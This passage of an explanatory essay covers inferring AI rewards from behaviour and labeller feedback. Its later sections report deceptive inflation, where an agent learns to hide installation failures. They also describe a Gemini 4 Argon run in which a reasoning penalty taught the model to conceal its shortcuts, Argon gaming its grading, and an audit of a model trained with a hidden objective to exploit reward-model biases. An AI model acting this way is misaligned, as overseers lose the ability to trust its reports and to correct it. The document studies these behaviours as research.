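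In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, so they don't need to model the planner. Given enough data, the network predicts the reward as well as the behaviour allows, even if the demonstrators act very badly. This requires later behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples, including the same kinds of mistakes.

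A developer could apply the idea to the confident and hedged answers by also having labellers compare pairs that experts have judged equally good. If labellers choose the confident answer 62% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 0.49, so about half of the original gap of 1 may be bias. This correction assumes that the bias adds to the value and is the same size on ordinary questions. The normative assumption is the experts' judgement that the answers are equally good.

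Irrationality can also make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing whether to pass a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person would avoid the hole whatever the rewards were worth, so their behaviour would not reveal which is larger. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more from this person, but one who assumes rationality would misread the choice.

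### Testing for a bias by intervening

An observer may be unable to detect a bias at all from ordinary behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities. The user learns from the results but may misperceive them. If the user sees a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, an option that really succeeds with probability μ seems to succeed with probability

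uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. The options then seem to succeed 52% and 76% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user is exactly as likely to make any given sequence of choices as an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart.

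This bias does little harm if the observer only wants to recommend the better option, because whenever u exceeds v, the better option still seems better. A bias does harm when it differs between options. If the user overlooks 80% of the failures of a favourite brand that works 20% of the time, it seems to work 84% of the time, and so seems better than a rival that works 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, this user's choices match those of an unbiased user whose favourite brand is good.

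Confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, can be easier to expose. Biechy and colleagues propose making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns and switches, while a biased user who is already confident in the option discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. They prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two as reliably as the observer wants, provided the user starts out confident enough. The test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on belief. If a user misses some successes but perceives every failure correctly, forced failures look the same to this user as to an unbiased one.

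*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a person who doesn't yet know what they want. They try various actions, and their average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. An observer can learn the best action by copying the person's latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards. Someone who gets 1 from thrillers and 0.9 from comedies may end up watching only thrillers, as would someone who gets nothing from comedies. An observer can recover the sizes if the person keeps making soft-optimal random choices while their estimates of the rewards improve.

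### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller often sees only a summary or a log of what an agent did. The label then reflects what the labeller believes happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

Suppose a program installation can succeed, fail visibly, or fail with the error message hidden. People value these outcomes at 2, 0 and −1, since a hidden failure causes trouble later. A success and a hidden failure produce the same clean log, and labellers believe that 90% of clean logs come from successes. They value each clean log at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, and so prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 85% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels accurately describes their judgements, and an agent trained on it learns to hide its errors.

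Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent makes its performance look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, where the agent spends effort reassuring the labeller. If a longer log made labellers certain that the installation was genuine, its score would rise from 1.7 to 2. The agent would gain by writing the log even if this wasted users' time, a loss of 0.2, and improved nothing.

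An observer who knows what the labellers see and believe can partly undo the damage. Let s and h be the values of a success and a hidden failure, with a visible failure at zero. The labels show that

0.9s + 0.1h = 1.7.

This fits the true values, s = 2 and h = −1, but also s = 1.7 and h = 1.7, or s = 1 and h = 8. Suppose a second group of labellers has learnt that the agent hides many failures and believes that only half of clean logs are genuine. Their judgements give 0.5s + 0.5h = 0.5, and the two equations have only one solution, s = 2 and h = −1. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback based on partial observations sometimes determines the return up to a constant, but in other cases leaves an ambiguity that more of the same feedback cannot remove.

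The calculation depends on knowing the labellers' beliefs. If the first group thought every clean log was genuine, its 1.7 would be the value of a success alone. It would help to ask labellers how likely they think a hidden failure is, and to let some of them inspect the finished installation.

### Labellers who want different things

Datasets usually merge the judgements of many people, and often don't record who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as a labeller's identity or goals, "hidden context". They prove that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning combines the labellers' views by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

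The best-fitting rewards under the Bradley-Terry model make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any other response, so if all pairs are compared equally often, ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

Suppose 55% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

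| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 110% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 145% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 45% |

The fitted reward ranks B first, although most labellers prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, the reward would have ranked A first, even though the labellers' views of A and B would have been the same. The inferred ranking of these two answers therefore depends partly on what else is in the dataset.

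Merging labellers' comparisons also loses information about how strongly they feel. Suppose 60% of labellers value A 3 units more than B, and 40% value B 8 units more than A. On average, labellers value B 1.4 units more than A. But both groups almost always choose their favourite, so the second group's stronger preference has little effect on the comparisons. A wins 57% of them, and the fitted reward favours A by 0.29.

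That average also requires an assumption, because a gap of 8 may mean that the second group cares more or only that it labels more consistently. Recording who gave each label would let developers separate the groups, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the data affects the labels. In their experiments with chat models, the method identified hidden context in a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it reduced the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

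### Objectives that agree until training separates them

Even if the scores match people's wishes on every response developers checked, they may not match them on other responses. For example, Razin and colleagues' two maths reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs but differed widely on another benchmark.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it moves the model towards whatever scores well. Suppose the training reward equals the intended objective on 99% of the starting model's responses to a prompt and is too high by 1 on the other 1%. If all the responses are equally good and β = 0.1, a soft-optimal model multiplies the odds of the overrated ones by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so they make up 99.6% of its answers. A developer who compared the two objectives on samples from the starting model would have found them nearly identical.

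*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) uses a real example from Google to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In an earlier training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (a form of reward hacking) was accidentally able to act on the model's written reasoning.

The table compares two objectives that such a penalty might teach, in idealised form.

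| Response | "Take no shortcuts" | "Mention no shortcuts" |
|---|---|---|
| Proper solution, no shortcut mentioned | No penalty | No penalty |
| Shortcut taken and mentioned | Penalty | Penalty |
| Shortcut taken but not mentioned | Penalty | No penalty |
| Proper solution that considers a shortcut and rejects it | No penalty | Penalty |

The objectives agree on the first two rows, and at the start of training almost all shortcuts were in the second. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

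If the rise of 26% is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80, but an observer who counted the telltale words would have seen that drop and thought the penalty was working.

The outcomes are also evidence about the reward. A soft-optimal model penalised equally for all shortcuts would take fewer of them but keep the same ratio of mentioned to unmentioned ones on each prompt. Here the ratio fell from 7.9 to 1 to 1.7 to 1, a drop of 1.5 in the log-odds. By the formula for the implicit reward, an unmentioned shortcut therefore received about 1.5β more reward than a mentioned one. This estimate is rough, because the figures combine many prompts and the run may not have been close to soft-optimal, but it still points to the second objective. An observer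 who could recognise unmentioned shortcuts could have made the estimate without knowing about the accident.

Google also compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first. Google changed one part of the process and observed the result, as Biechy and colleagues did by forcing failures, so the comparison supports a causal conclusion that the first run alone could not.

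A developer who suspects that two objectives have been confused can look for responses that the two would score differently and test those directly. Here, that means checking the solutions themselves for shortcuts, even when the reasoning that accompanies them looks innocent. The difficulty is thinking of the second objective, since nothing in the first two rows of the table suggests it.

### Whether the model pursues the reward

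An inferred reward describes what a model does. Every language model is soft-optimal for some reward, so finding one is no evidence that the model represents that reward or acts on it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

One view is that a description is useful if it predicts behaviour, whatever happens inside the model. People predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without asking how it represents winning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far such predictions extend. It assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what the agent might do in an environment where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone, because agents with different internal models can behave identically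 in the old environment and differently in the new one.

A version of the earlier tool example shows where such a range comes from. A soft-optimal model with a uniform reference and β = 1 calls a tool 73% of the time instead of answering from memory. It might value a successful call at 1 and believe that the tool always works, or value it at 2 and believe that the tool works half the time. If the developers then convince the model that the tool never fails, it will still call the tool 73% of the time in the first case, but 88% of the time in the second. The original behaviour is the same in both cases, so the developers can't use it to predict which rate they will see.

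*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a general limit. Without further restrictions, choices don't determine the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs all at once, but knowing one of them helps identify the others. For example, if a serving player's reward is known to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the player's choices can reveal what they believe about their chances of winning.

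*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) takes the opposing view that a trained agent won't necessarily want reward. Training can make high-scoring responses more likely without the network ever receiving the score as an input or representing it, so Turner argued that reward should be seen as something that reinforces whatever computations led to it.

On this view, it is useful to ask which tendencies training makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. A trait could spread because it raises the score or because it occurs alongside something else that does. In both cases, the inferred reward would be higher for responses with the trait, since it reflects only how much more likely the responses have become.

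The two views can agree on a model's behaviour in training and still lead to different expectations about its later behaviour. Suppose a model has learnt to write code that passes a set of tests. Its objective might be to pass the tests or to solve the user's problem, or it might be repeating habits that worked. If the tests are good, all three produce the same code. Once it discovers a flaw in the tests, a model whose objective is to pass them has a reason to exploit the flaw at once, while one that relies on habit would do so only if the situation resembled one that training had rewarded.

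Google says that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. We would expect this from a model that pursued its score, but also from one that had been rewarded for similar tricks before, so we can't tell from these incidents what motivated Argon.

### Finding an objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied the question in a model whose objective they had chosen. They first trained it on invented documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and held out the rest.

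The model also exploited the biases the researchers had held back, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would explain the behaviour that training rewarded, but not why the model acted on biases it had only read about. A general aim of pleasing reward models explains both. The researchers distinguished between two possible motives by changing what the model believed about its graders and seeing whether its behaviour changed to match.

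They then asked four teams, who didn't know what the objective was, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to make the model reveal its aims, and examining its internal activations with sparse autoencoders, the same kind of network that Beigi and colleagues used on recovered rewards. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

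One team's failure doesn't prove that behaviour was insufficient, since better prompts might have exposed the objective. The successes also came in an unusually favourable case, because the objective was single and coherent, and invented documents describing it could be found in the training data. An objective that emerged by accident from ordinary training might be vaguer, or might have no document that names it.
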